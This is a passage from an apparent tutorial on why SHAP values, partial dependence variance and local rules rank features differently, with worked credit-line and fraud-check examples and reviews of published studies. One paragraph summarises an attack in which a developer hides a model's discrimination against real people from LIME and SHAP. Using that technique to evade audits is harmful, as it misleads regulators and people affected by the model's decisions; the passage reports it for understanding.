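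The other reason is that a rule leaves out any unnecessary feature. Once we know that an applicant has no job, we learn nothing more about the line from their payment history. The rules for unemployed applicants therefore omit payment history, while employment appears in every rule.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows the same thing with a model that scores film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 if the review contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good", and 0 if it contains none of these. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9.

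The minimal sufficient set for this score is "very" and "good", since "nice" changes nothing when both are present. The Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". So "nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very" but isn't in the sufficient set.

This is because the Shapley value includes orders in which we learn that the review contains "nice" before we know about "very good". Learning this raises the score to 0.7, or by 0.1 if we already know about "good". A sufficient set concerns only the complete review, where "nice" has no effect. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a similar explanation and argues that some of the sets of features in the Shapley average should not count.

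The credit-line model shows the same mismatch on a much smaller scale. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a prediction if no minimal sufficient set contains it. For an employed applicant without collateral, employment guarantees approval, so collateral is irrelevant. Yet its SHAP value for the decision is −0.002, because lacking collateral slightly lowers the chance of approval when we don't know whether the applicant has a job.

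A rule can also leave out features that the model uses but whose effects cancel out. Camburu and colleagues describe a second model that adds up separate scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. In one review, the positive comments on appearance score +1, the positive comments on smell score +0.6 and the negative comments on taste score −0.6. The total is 1, and the words about appearance are enough to produce it, so the minimal sufficient set contains no words about smell or taste.

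#### The same SHAP value with different rules

Local rules sometimes differ between two cases that look identical under the other methods. Suppose half of all applicants have a job and, independently, half have a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the applicant can't). One lender approves anyone with at least one of these, and another approves only those with both. Consider an applicant at the first lender who has both, and one at the second who has only a job.

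| | First lender: either is enough | Second lender: both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Job and guarantor | Job, no guarantor |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |
| Main effect of having a job | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Job's share of the interaction | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| SHAP value of having a job | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {job} and {guarantor} | {guarantor} |

For the first applicant, having a job would be enough for approval even without the guarantor. For the second, having a job makes no difference, because the lack of a guarantor is enough for refusal. The SHAP values, partial dependence and interaction are the same for both applicants.

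*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) uses this kind of example to argue for labelling features as well as scoring them. Oh calls a feature redundant if the others can replace most of its effect, as with the first applicant's job, and gated if another feature switches its effect off, as with the second applicant's job. The method chooses a label by measuring the feature's effect by itself, its effect when the other features keep the case's values, and the effect of the other features without it.

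On eight real datasets, 45 to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. The labels depend partly on the smallest effect the user considers worth counting, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously. Still, they suggest that a SHAP value often doesn't show whether a feature would appear in a rule.

#### How redundancy affects a ranking

Over a whole population, redundancy can turn a small difference in importance between two features into a large one. Suppose 60% of applicants have a job, half still have a guarantor, and the lender approves anyone with either. Having a job is now slightly more important than having a guarantor by both SHAP (0.24 and 0.20) and PDV (0.245 and 0.20).

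An applicant with both a job and a guarantor could receive either rule, and a program that selects rules for high coverage always returns the job rule. The job then appears in 80% of all rules and the guarantor in 40%. If we instead count all the minimal sufficient sets, as Yu and colleagues do, the figures are 65% and 55%, so most of the gap came from reporting only one of two equally valid explanations.

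### Correlated features

Correlation plays no part in the credit-line model, but in real data it can affect all three methods. The difference is clearest between interventional and conditional versions of the same measure, which gave different results for the two credit bureaus that always agree.

Fumagalli and colleagues simulated a model with four features, one of which it doesn't use. With uncorrelated features, the two versions gave the same results. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version gave all four equally high pure effects, including the unused one. The full effects were small, because any three features carried nearly all the information in the fourth. A user could conclude from the pure effects that every feature matters, or from the full effects that hardly any does.

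The rule that the standard deviation of the SHAP values can't be below PDV fails when features are correlated, even if we use the interventional version throughout. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a good report from bureau A or bureau B, the two bureaus always agree, and 20% of applicants have good reports. The lender would approve everyone if all applicants had a good report from A, and 20% if none did, because those 20% would still have a good report from B. The PDV of A's report is therefore 0.8 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32.

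SHAP compares each decision with the average, which is 0.2. Applicants with good reports are 0.8 above it and the rest are 0.2 below. The two bureaus contribute equally, so each gets half of the difference, giving SHAP values of +0.4 and −0.1. Their standard deviation is only 0.2. PDV is larger because it includes the lender's decisions on applicants who don't exist, those with a bad report from A and a good one from B.

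Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) point out in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that we can still use functional ANOVA on correlated data if we draw each feature separately from its own distribution. The variances then add up again, but they describe an artificial population in which the features are independent, so a feature's importance there may differ from its importance among real cases.

### Telling the causes apart

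If two rankings differ, it makes sense to check the output and the summary first. Both are easy to check, and in the credit-line model they explain every difference except employment ranking first in the rules for the credit line. The other causes involve the model and the data, and changing a setting may not remove them.

A disagreement can disappear for more than one reason. SHAP and PDV rank the lender's features in the same order if we use a standard deviation for both, but also if we explain the decision instead of the credit line. The second change works only because collateral has little influence on the decision. Both methods explained the credit line, so the choice of output can't have caused them to differ. To find the cause, we should therefore change only something that differs between the two methods.

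| Cause | Where it creates disagreement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistic | Between SHAP and PDV, especially for rare features | Use the standard deviation of the SHAP values instead of the average absolute value |
| Output explained | Between rules and the other two | Recalculate SHAP and PDV for the decision |
| Interactions | Between PDV and the other two | Compare PDV with the standard deviation of the SHAP values, and check whether the ICE curves have different shapes |
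| Redundancy | Between rules and the other two | List all minimal sufficient sets for each case instead of one rule |
| Correlation | Between any of the three, and between versions of one method | Calculate the interventional and conditional versions of the same measure |

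## How large is the disagreement on real models?

The credit-line model is an artificial case, so it can't show how often the three methods disagree in practice. Few studies, if any, calculate SHAP values, partial dependence variance and local rules for the same real model. The evidence comes instead from studies that compare two methods at a time, and researchers measure agreement in several ways.

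### Overlap and rank correlation

The simplest measure is top-k overlap, the share of features that appear on both methods' lists of the k most important features. In the credit-line model, the top two features are payment history and employment under SHAP, and collateral and payment history under PDV. The lists share one of two features, so the overlap is 50%. For the top feature alone, it is 0%. For the top three, it must be 100% because the model has only three features.

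Some studies use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Here that is one out of three, or 0.33. Two equally long lists that share half their features always score 0.33, so the index can make agreement look worse than it is.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the features. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The most common version is Spearman's. If d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features,

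ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Payment history moves from first under SHAP to second under PDV, employment from second to third, and collateral from third to first. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is −0.5. Kendall's τ compares pairs of features instead. SHAP and PDV both rank payment history above employment but order the other two pairs differently, so τ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. Comparing the rules with either SHAP or PDV gives the same figures.

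Two methods can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about the most important feature. Suppose they rank 20 features in the same order, except that the first feature in one ranking comes last in the other. The Spearman correlation is still 0.71, and it is 0.90 if that feature falls only to twelfth place. The correlation can also be low when the methods agree on the top features. If they rank the top five in the same order but reverse the other 15, the correlation is only 0.16, although most users would say the methods agree.

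### SHAP and partial dependence

In 2026, Minyeong Kim compared SHAP, partial dependence, accumulated local effects (ALE) and LIME. LIME, like SHAP, credits features with parts of a prediction. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Kim used four types of model, three of them built from decision trees, and three datasets: German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), Heart Disease (270 patients) and Adult (48,842 people).

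The rank correlation between SHAP and partial dependence ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. Kim describes this as consistently high and calls the two methods "a reliable cross-validation pair". The figures show that the methods usually agree about which features matter a lot and which matter little. But even a correlation of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that they rank the same feature first, as the example with 20 features shows.

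Each method is also a poor check on the other, because interventional SHAP uses partial dependence for its coalition values. Arbitrary predictions for impossible cases could therefore distort the results of both methods in the same way.

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* found strong agreement between main effects and SHAP, which we would expect if interactions are weak in most models built from tabular data. Rare values could still make the measures disagree. In the Adult data, a few people have very large capital gains or losses, so PDV would probably rank those features higher than mean absolute SHAP does, as it did with collateral.

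*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores the predictions made from each method's explanations. SHAP came first and LIME last, with partial dependence and ALE in between. In one version of the test, SHAP scored 0.895 and partial dependence 0.890, but in a comparison of the methods' reliability SHAP's lead was 0.096. ALE did no better than partial dependence overall. It does better when features depend on each other but worse when they interact, and real data contains both. These scores measure how informative an explanation is about the predictions, so two explanations could score equally well and still rank the features differently.

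Kim also added an artificial feature to the Heart Disease data that had a correlation of 0.9 with an existing one. The feature that SHAP had ranked first dropped to seventh. The new model can rely partly on the near-copy, so some of the drop may reflect a real change in the model.

### SHAP and Anchors

Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, come closest to a direct comparison of SHAP with local rules. They trained several types of model on 21 datasets and used Anchors to generate rules that explain the predictions. If a rule mentioned three features, they compared those with the three features that SHAP ranked highest for the same case.

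They also compared the rules with permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts after we shuffle one feature's values among the cases. It gives one global ranking per model. SHAP took too long to calculate for the support vector machine, which isn't made of trees, so only the global comparison is available for that model.

| Model | Ranking compared with the rules | Average Jaccard index | Median Jaccard index | Average rank correlation (Kendall) |
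|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| XGBoost (also made of trees) | SHAP | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Random forest | Permutation importance | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| XGBoost | Permutation importance | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Support vector machine | Permutation importance | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

A Jaccard index of 0.33 means that half of the features in a rule are among the features SHAP ranks highest. For the random forests, the middle half of the results ran from 0.2 to 0.6, or from a third of the features to three quarters. Picking features at random from a dataset with many features would give much less agreement, but some of the 21 datasets have only four or five features, so some overlap is hard to avoid. The rank correlations are harder to interpret, because the features in a rule have no scores.

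Surprisingly, the XGBoost rules matched a global ranking better than they matched the SHAP values of the cases they explained. One possible reason is that SHAP usually explains an XGBoost model's log-odds, while a rule explains the predicted class. Permutation importance also depends on the predicted class if it measures the loss of accuracy.

Kozielski and colleagues give examples from a model that used 17 measurements of blood cells to predict whether a child with leukaemia had a genetic abnormality. For one patient, the anchor contained the two measurements with the highest SHAP values and three from outside SHAP's top five. For a second patient, whom the model classified wrongly, the anchor again shared two of its five measurements with SHAP's top five, but it left out the one that SHAP ranked first.

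Another model used ten features to predict whether loan applicants were good or bad risks. One applicant's anchor had ten conditions, one for each feature. The overlap with SHAP was therefore perfect, since any two lists of all ten features must match, but the rule covered only 0.8% of cases and gave the applicant very little information. A rule using only loan duration and loan amount, the two features with the highest SHAP values, had the same precision and more than twice the coverage.

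That shorter rule came from Kozielski and colleagues' own method, which uses the importance ranking to build rules. It first looks for conditions on the highest-ranked feature, then also allows conditions on the next feature, and so on. Using SHAP rankings raised the average Jaccard index from 0.42 to 0.76 for random forests and from 0.34 to 0.78 for XGBoost. These rules had higher precision than the anchors but covered fewer cases.

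The method guarantees higher agreement, but the precision of the new rules suggests that a case often has several good rules, some of which use the features that SHAP ranks highly. Part of the disagreement between SHAP and Anchors therefore comes from which rule Anchors happens to return. We can't tell how large that part is, because Anchors tests its rules on artificial cases that mix values from different real cases, while Kozielski and colleagues test theirs only on real cases.

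### Features that another feature switches off

Amoukou and Brunel compared SHAP and LIME with sufficient sets on simulated data, where the relevant features are known. The outcome is X₁ + X₂ if X₅ is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ if X₅ is positive. Another 95 features have no effect, so three features matter in any one case. The sufficient sets contained 99% of the relevant features, while SHAP's top three contained 73% and LIME's contained 50%.

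Suppose X₅ is positive and the features are independent with an average of zero. If we learn X₁ before X₅, the expected outcome changes by half of X₁, because there is still a 50% chance that X₁ affects the outcome. If we learn X₅ first, learning X₁ changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives X₁ a SHAP value of a quarter of X₁, and the same reasoning gives X₃ a SHAP value of three quarters of X₃. SHAP therefore ranks X₁ above X₃ when X₁ is more than three times as large, even though X₁ has no effect on that outcome and a sufficient set leaves it out.

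This should happen only in a minority of cases. But Amoukou and Brunel report that SHAP gave X₁ and X₂ more importance than X₃, X₄ and X₅ on average across 1,000 cases with a positive X₅. The calculation above predicts the opposite order, and the features in the simulation were only weakly correlated (about 0.14). An error in estimating the SHAP values may explain the discrepancy, so the 73% is probably the safer figure.

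Averaging over a whole population reduced the disagreement. On the data with two interlocking crescents, SHAP and the sufficient sets both gave the three relevant features the highest average importance, although SHAP also gave some to irrelevant ones. The two could still differ in individual cases. In one, a single coordinate and the feature that flips the class were enough to determine the prediction, but SHAP also gave noticeable credit to the other coordinate. Kozielski and colleagues compared rules with SHAP case by case, so their figures may overstate how much the global rankings would differ.

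### Rules and word importance in reviews

Local rules can differ from importance scores even when the model's score has no interactions. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, used logistic regression to decide whether reviews were positive. Each word adds a known amount to the log-odds, so we can rank the words in a review without an explanation method. SHAP values for the log-odds depend on the same amounts, measured from their averages.

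The average Jaccard index between the words in each anchor and an equal number of top-ranked words was 0.67 for restaurant reviews, 0.29 for Yelp reviews and 0.22 for IMDB film reviews. IMDB reviews tend to be long, so more combinations of words could determine the class. LIME matched the model's ranking better than Anchors did.

Lopardo and Garreau also used very small models to see where the differences come from. One model classifies a review as positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives weight to each of them, with the most on "good". Anchors returns only "good", because that word is enough for a positive classification and makes the shortest rule.

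In another example, the settings of Anchors can remove a word from the explanation. The model classifies a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor contains both words. If we add a fifth "very", the anchor contains only "good", although the model still requires both.

This happens because of how Anchors tests rules on text. To test whether "good" is enough, it makes copies of the review and deletes each of the other words with a probability of one half, treating every "very" separately. If "very" occurs four times, all four disappear in one test out of 16, so "good" has a precision of 93.75%, just below the usual threshold of 95%. If it occurs five times, all five disappear in only one test out of 32, so the precision rises to 96.9% and the shorter rule passes. The explanation then leaves out "very", even though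 the model's prediction depends on it.

### Counting the rules in a forest

*XALIGN* takes rules directly from a random forest and compares them with SHAP and LIME. Every path through a tree, from the first question to a prediction, counts as a rule. The tool shows how many rules use each range of a feature's values, next to the average SHAP and LIME values for the same range. The user judges by eye whether the counts and averages match.

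The methods agreed considerably on a forest of 200 trees trained on German Credit. Loan duration and credit amount appeared in more rules than any other numerical features and also had the strongest attributions. All the methods associated savings below 100 Deutsche Marks with a bad credit risk.

For other instalment plans, however, SHAP and LIME agreed with each other but the rules pointed in the opposite direction. The attributions for fully repaid earlier loans pointed towards bad risk, but few rules used those categories. The attributions for overdrawn checking accounts also pointed towards bad risk, while the rules showed no clear direction.

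In a second test, a forest classified 2,148 weather events by whether ice in the clouds appeared in a weather model, in observations or in both. The lowest height of the event appeared in many rules for all three classes, but its attributions were mostly close to zero. *XALIGN* explains that a question near the bottom of a tree may affect very few cases but still adds to the rule count just as one at the top does. SHAP gives such a question little weight because it rarely changes a prediction.

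This exaggerates the difference between rules and attributions. Our measure of rule importance counts cases instead of rules, so a rule that applies to almost nobody has almost no influence. As with LORE, the paths can also contain unnecessary conditions. The mismatch over height therefore doesn't show that Anchors and SHAP would disagree about that feature.

### Disagreement among attribution methods

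Methods of the same kind can also differ a lot. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compared methods that explain single predictions, including LIME, SHAP and two that use a model's gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes). It didn't include partial dependence.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) measured the overlap between the features listed by SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which credits features in the order that a decision tree uses them. Each explanation of a transaction listed six of 111 features. On average, about three of the six features in SHAP's list (53%) also appeared in TreeInterpreter's, while two random lists would share about 5% of their features.

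This overlap is close to the median of one half between SHAP and Anchors, even though SHAP and TreeInterpreter both divide a prediction among the features. The comparison is rough, because agreeing on six features out of 111 is harder than agreeing on two or three in a small dataset. But it suggests that the difference between shares and rules doesn't explain all of the disagreement between SHAP and Anchors.

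*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that for a heart disease model, TreeInterpreter and one version of SHAP had the same top ten features in the same order, while LIME produced a different ranking. On a cervical cancer dataset, two versions of SHAP had the same top ten features, but LIME and a third version of SHAP agreed least with the other methods. The choice of SHAP software can therefore also affect which features rank highest.

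Kim found even larger differences between datasets. The rank correlation between SHAP and LIME was 0.92 on Heart Disease but −0.47 on Adult, where features that ranked high in one method tended to rank low in the other.

LIME was also unstable on datasets with many features. The Jaccard index for its top three features was 0.52, about the value for two lists that share two of their three features. SHAP's rankings were much more stable. But random noise in LIME would normally pull a positive correlation toward zero, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of −0.47. The two methods must have been measuring different things on that dataset.

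### Splitting the data into regions

If interactions cause a disagreement, we may be able to remove it by explaining different parts of the data separately. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem* illustrates this with a model of five independent features, x₀ to x₄, whose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The prediction is x₀ if x₁ is zero or more, and x₂ otherwise. The model doesn't use x₃ or x₄.

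The paper reports that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance disagree strongly about x₁. The model is simple enough to calculate all three exactly. We can add local rules to the comparison by finding the minimal sufficient sets for the sign of the prediction.

| Measure | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDV | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance (average squared change) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
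| Average share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it | 62.5% | 75% | 62.5% |

x₁ has zero importance under PDV but the highest importance of any feature under the rules. Its partial dependence curve is flat because the average prediction is zero whether the model uses x₀ or x₂. But x₁ determines which of them the model uses, so it appears in at least one sufficient set for every case. If x₀ and x₂ have the same sign, there is also a second sufficient set that doesn't include x₁.

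*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem* proposes splitting the data in two at a threshold on one feature and explaining each region separately. Here the best split is at x₁ = 0. The prediction is x₀ in one region and x₂ in the other. In each region, all four measures rank the feature that determines the prediction first and give every other feature zero, so they agree completely.

However, x₁ now has no importance in either region's ranking, although it decides which region a case belongs to. Anyone who looks only at the rankings will miss its importance.

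Sometimes several splits are also equally good. For example, the earlier model predicts A × B plus a small effect of D. Every method ranks B first in both regions if we split on A, but A first if we split on B, so the ranking depends on which split we choose.

With real data we don't know the formula, so a program has to search for the split, as Herbinger and colleagues' method does for partial dependence. Each further split leaves fewer cases in a region, so the estimates are less certain.

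Splitting also can't remove disagreements that interactions don't cause. Splitting the lender's applicants by employment removes the only interaction in the credit-line model. Among employed applicants, payment history has an importance of 4.0 under both SHAP and PDV, but collateral has 1.18 under SHAP and 4.2 under PDV. The two methods still rank different features first because they summarise rare values differently.

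If we split by collateral instead, SHAP and PDV both rank payment history first and employment second in each region. They agree only because collateral, the feature they disagreed about, no longer varies within a region and so drops out of the comparison. A program that chose splits only to reduce disagreement could also remove disputed features this way.

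## Does disagreement mean that one explanation is wrong?

Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. The three rankings for the credit-line model disagree because they measure different things, and we calculated each one exactly. In other cases, an explanation can be wrong, and disagreement may be the first sign of it.

### Errors, misreadings and conflicts

Sometimes a method misestimates the quantity it is meant to measure. Suppose we run SHAP on the credit-line model with a background of 100 randomly chosen applicants. In 13% of such samples, nobody offers collateral. Applicants without collateral then get a SHAP value of 0 for it instead of −0.6, and collateral's mean absolute SHAP falls from 1.18 to 0.6. That is wrong as an estimate for the whole population, and a larger sample would correct it.

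A method can also calculate its own quantity correctly while the reader mistakes the result for the answer to a different question. An employed applicant with a good history and no collateral has a SHAP value of −0.6 for collateral. Offering collateral would raise the applicant's line by 30, from 9 to 39, but the applicant might conclude from the SHAP value that it would rise by only 0.6. The −0.6 is correct, but it compares the applicant with a population in which hardly anyone has collateral. Sarpong and Commey list this kind of reading among several that have appeared in published papers, and say that no standard attribution method supports it without strong extra assumptions.

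A dishonest developer can exploit such misreadings. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates in its decisions about real people but not on the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations look harmless because they describe the model's behaviour on those cases, and readers are misled if they take them to describe how it treats real people.

The remaining possibility is a conflict, in which two methods meant to measure the same thing give different results. Either at least one of them is wrong, or nobody has defined precisely what they should measure. Interventional and conditional SHAP values for the unused credit bureau report conflict only when we haven't specified which version we mean.

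### Checking for a conflict

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement between attribution methods:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare how they treat missing features, and which background or baseline they use.
3. Estimate each method's error by comparing its result with a run that uses more computation.
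4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything has matched so far.

On the credit-line model, comparing the rules with SHAP and PDV fails at the first step, because the rules explain the decision, while SHAP and PDV explain the credit line. Recalculating SHAP and PDV for the decision fixes that. But the second step is hard to apply to rules, which don't divide a prediction among features, so Sarpong and Commey treat Anchors as a boundary case.

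SHAP and PDV pass every step of the protocol. Both explain the credit line and use the same averages over the same population, and neither has any estimation error. Under the protocol, we would therefore report a substantive disagreement, although the rankings differ only because one method averages absolute values and the other takes a standard deviation. Sarpong and Commey wrote the protocol for explanations of a single prediction, which need no summary. To compare global rankings, we have to add a check that both methods summarise the population in the same way.

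In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues use a narrower definition of disagreement. They describe an explanation by three choices:

- how it fills in missing features, which can be from a fixed baseline, from the whole population or only from cases that match the known features
- what it explains, which can be one prediction, the variance of the predictions or the model's accuracy
- how much of each interaction it credits to a feature, which can be nothing, a share or all of it

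Two explanations disagree only if they explain the same thing and differ because of missing features or interactions. Herbinger and colleagues don't compare local explanations with global ones, because the two types describe "fundamentally different aspects" of a model.

By this definition, SHAP and PDV don't disagree about the lender, because SHAP explains single predictions and PDV explains variance. We can make them comparable by looking at one applicant. For the applicant with a line of 9, payment history has a main effect of +3.2 and a SHAP value of +3.6, which includes half of its interaction with employment. That counts as a disagreement, although payment history ranks first either way. Collateral gets −0.6 from both, so they don't disagree about it, even though it moves from last place under SHAP to first under PDV. The definition is good at isolating differences in how methods treat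 the model, but it leaves out the differences in summary that produced our two rankings.

### The case that Shapley values are wrong

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang reject the view that Shapley values and rules differ only because they measure different things. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, they argue that Shapley values are a misleading measure of importance and that every tool based on them is fundamentally flawed. They support this with models in which a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set has a larger Shapley value than features that do belong to one.

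Their main example has four yes-or-no features. We can think of it as a bank's fraud check, which flags a payment if it is online and fails exactly one of three security tests. (We can suppose that another system has already blocked any payment that fails more than one.) All 16 combinations of features are equally likely.

| Security tests failed | Number of combinations | Online payment | Payment in a shop |
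|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No flag | No flag |
| One | 3 | Flag | No flag |
| Two or three | 4 | No flag | No flag |

An online payment that passes all three tests gets no flag. The three passes guarantee this result whether or not the payment is online, and two would not be enough. The three passes are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, which doesn't include being online.

We find the Shapley value of being online by calculating how much the chance of a flag changes when we learn that the payment was online.

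| Tests we already know it passed | Chance of a flag | Chance if we also know it was online | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 | +0.1875 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row accounts for a quarter of the possible orders, so the Shapley value is the average of the last column, +0.172. All the Shapley values must add up to −0.1875, which is this payment's result of 0 minus the average result. That leaves −0.120 for each test. The one feature outside the sufficient set therefore has the largest Shapley value, ignoring signs.

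Conversely, a feature can have a Shapley value of 0 even though it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, by the same two researchers, includes a model that we can think of as a lender who uses bureau A's report for existing customers and bureau B's for new ones. A new customer has good reports from both, and the lender approves the application. Being a new customer has a Shapley value of 0, but together with a good report from B it forms a minimal sufficient set.

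#### How common these cases are

*Explainability is NOT a Game* examines all 65,534 possible models that have four yes-or-no features and don't always give the same answer. Of these, 62% have at least one case in which a feature outside every minimal sufficient set has a larger Shapley value than a feature inside one. But each model has 16 cases, and this happens in at most about 10% of all cases. The outside feature ranks first in only 0.16% of them.

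We can't infer much about trained models from these figures, because most of the 65,534 truth tables look nothing like a rule that anyone would learn from data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that a feature outside every minimal sufficient set can rank first in models with any number of features from four up. It also gives a lower bound on the number of models in which such a feature outranks one inside a set. For ten features, the bound is 2²⁴⁷ − 1, a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. The true number may be far higher, but the proof doesn't show that the problem is common.

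#### The premise about relevance

The argument depends on the premise that a feature is relevant to a prediction only if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature outside all of these sets "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". They point out that once we fix the features in a sufficient set, the others can take any value without changing the prediction, and they prefer the simplest sufficient explanation. A feature outside all the minimal sufficient sets also never belongs to a minimal set of changes that would reverse the decision.

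Shapley values get the order wrong if we accept the premise, but the fraud check gives us a reason to doubt that premise. The payment would have been flagged if it had failed any one test, but only because it was online. For the same payment in a shop, the result of a single test would have made no difference. It seems odd to call being online absolutely unimportant when the importance of every test depends on it.

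The Shapley value of +0.172 is also correct for the quantity it measures, but the example refutes a careless description of that quantity. Before SHAP existed, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) recommended Shapley values partly because a feature with no influence on a prediction gets zero. This is true if "no influence" means that the feature never changes the value of any coalition, but not if it means that the feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Someone who uses SHAP to find out which facts settled a decision is relying on the second meaning and may well be misled.

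The signs of the SHAP values partly help. Being online has a positive value, which points towards a flag, and the three tests have negative ones. If we want to know why the payment got no flag and look only at the negative values, we find exactly the three tests. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because being online isn't needed to change the decision either, and because the signs don't separate the two groups of features in every model. Their own counts suggest that signs usually help, though. There are 105,184 instances of an outside feature outranking an inside one, but only 11,776 if both must have the same sign. Mean absolute SHAP discards the signs, so they can't help us read a global ranking based on it.

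### Two valid explanations of one prediction

Camburu and colleagues had already drawn a different conclusion from similar examples. They argue that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets are both correct explanations, but that neither is always complete. Their film-review model scores "The movie was good, it was actually nice." at 0.7. The minimal sufficient set is "nice", while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good".

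With both explanations, we can work out that "nice" is enough and that "good" is a substitute for it. We can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether the model needs both words, or from the sufficient set alone that without "nice", the model would have used "good" and the score would still have been 0.6.

Some evidence also suggests that people will give credit to a substitute. Camburu and colleagues recount an experiment by Lundberg and Lee in which three people score 5, 4 and 0 and earn money according to the highest score. All the participants divided the money as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. The person who scored 4 received 2, although the group would have earned the same amount without them. The evidence is weak, since Camburu and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee don't report how many people took part or what instructions they received, but it counts against treating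 the premise about relevance as obvious.

Each kind of explanation can also give a false impression of how a model works. One of Camburu and colleagues' models scores only the smell of a beer and links each opinion to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the score comes from "peculiar" and "smell", but the Shapley value of "Tastes" is twice as large as that of "peculiar". "Tastes" gets credit because, without it, the model would link "horrible" to the smell.

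Another model scores only the taste. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the second "amazing" belongs to a minimal sufficient set, because the model links it to the taste if we delete "smell". The Shapley values describe this model better, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. Marques-Silva and Huang could reply that their sets are stricter. Their sets must guarantee the prediction whatever replaces the first "amazing", including "horrible", so the second wouldn't qualify.

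The criticism has had a mixed reception. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* states that the NeurIPS conference rejected it in 2023 and refers readers to the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. People who accept the premise about relevance can use formal feature attribution, which gives zero to any feature that appears in no minimal sufficient set.

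### What the impossibility theorems prove

The applicant who expected collateral to add 0.6 was using a SHAP value to predict the effect of a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies how well this can work for methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, so that its shares add up to the whole difference. It is linear in the paper's sense if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its effect were the whole model.

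Suppose a lender's model adds up separate effects, one of which is the effect of income. Linearity lets us consider income alone, and completeness then fixes its share:

share of income = effect at the applicant's income − average effect over the population

This formula doesn't include the slope, which we need to predict the effect of a pay rise. Suppose that incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 thousand and that three lenders each set credit lines from income alone. An applicant earning 50 gets a credit line of 5 from all three.

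| How the credit line depends on income | SHAP value of income | PDV of income | Effect of a small pay rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 10 | 0 | 2.9 | Higher line |
| Falls steadily from 10 to 0 | 0 | 2.9 | Lower line |
| Is 5 for everyone | 0 | 0 | None |

The example is easy to construct because this applicant's income is exactly average, but a flexible model can produce the same problem for other applicants and other SHAP values. Its predictions can rise or fall near the applicant, as long as its predictions elsewhere bring the average to what the SHAP value requires. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that infinitely many pairs of models have the same attribution but behave completely differently near the case being explained, and that infinitely many pairs have different attributions but behave identically near it.

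Suppose we use an attribution to test whether a model's prediction rises or falls with a feature. We measure the test's chance of being right on the rising model where it is least accurate, and on the falling model where it is least accurate. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each. No test that uses only a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorems apply only to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which usually includes neural networks but not linear models. The feature must also take more than a few values, which excludes the yes-or-no features of the credit-line model, and the background must include values beyond the range of changes we are asking about. Most users may not need a guarantee that holds for the worst model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the methods can fail on average, both in theory for a family of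 polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

These theorems compare an attribution with the model's behaviour near a case, not one attribution method with another. They therefore don't prove that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite them as proof of this. They also don't show that a SHAP value is wrong as a measure of a feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

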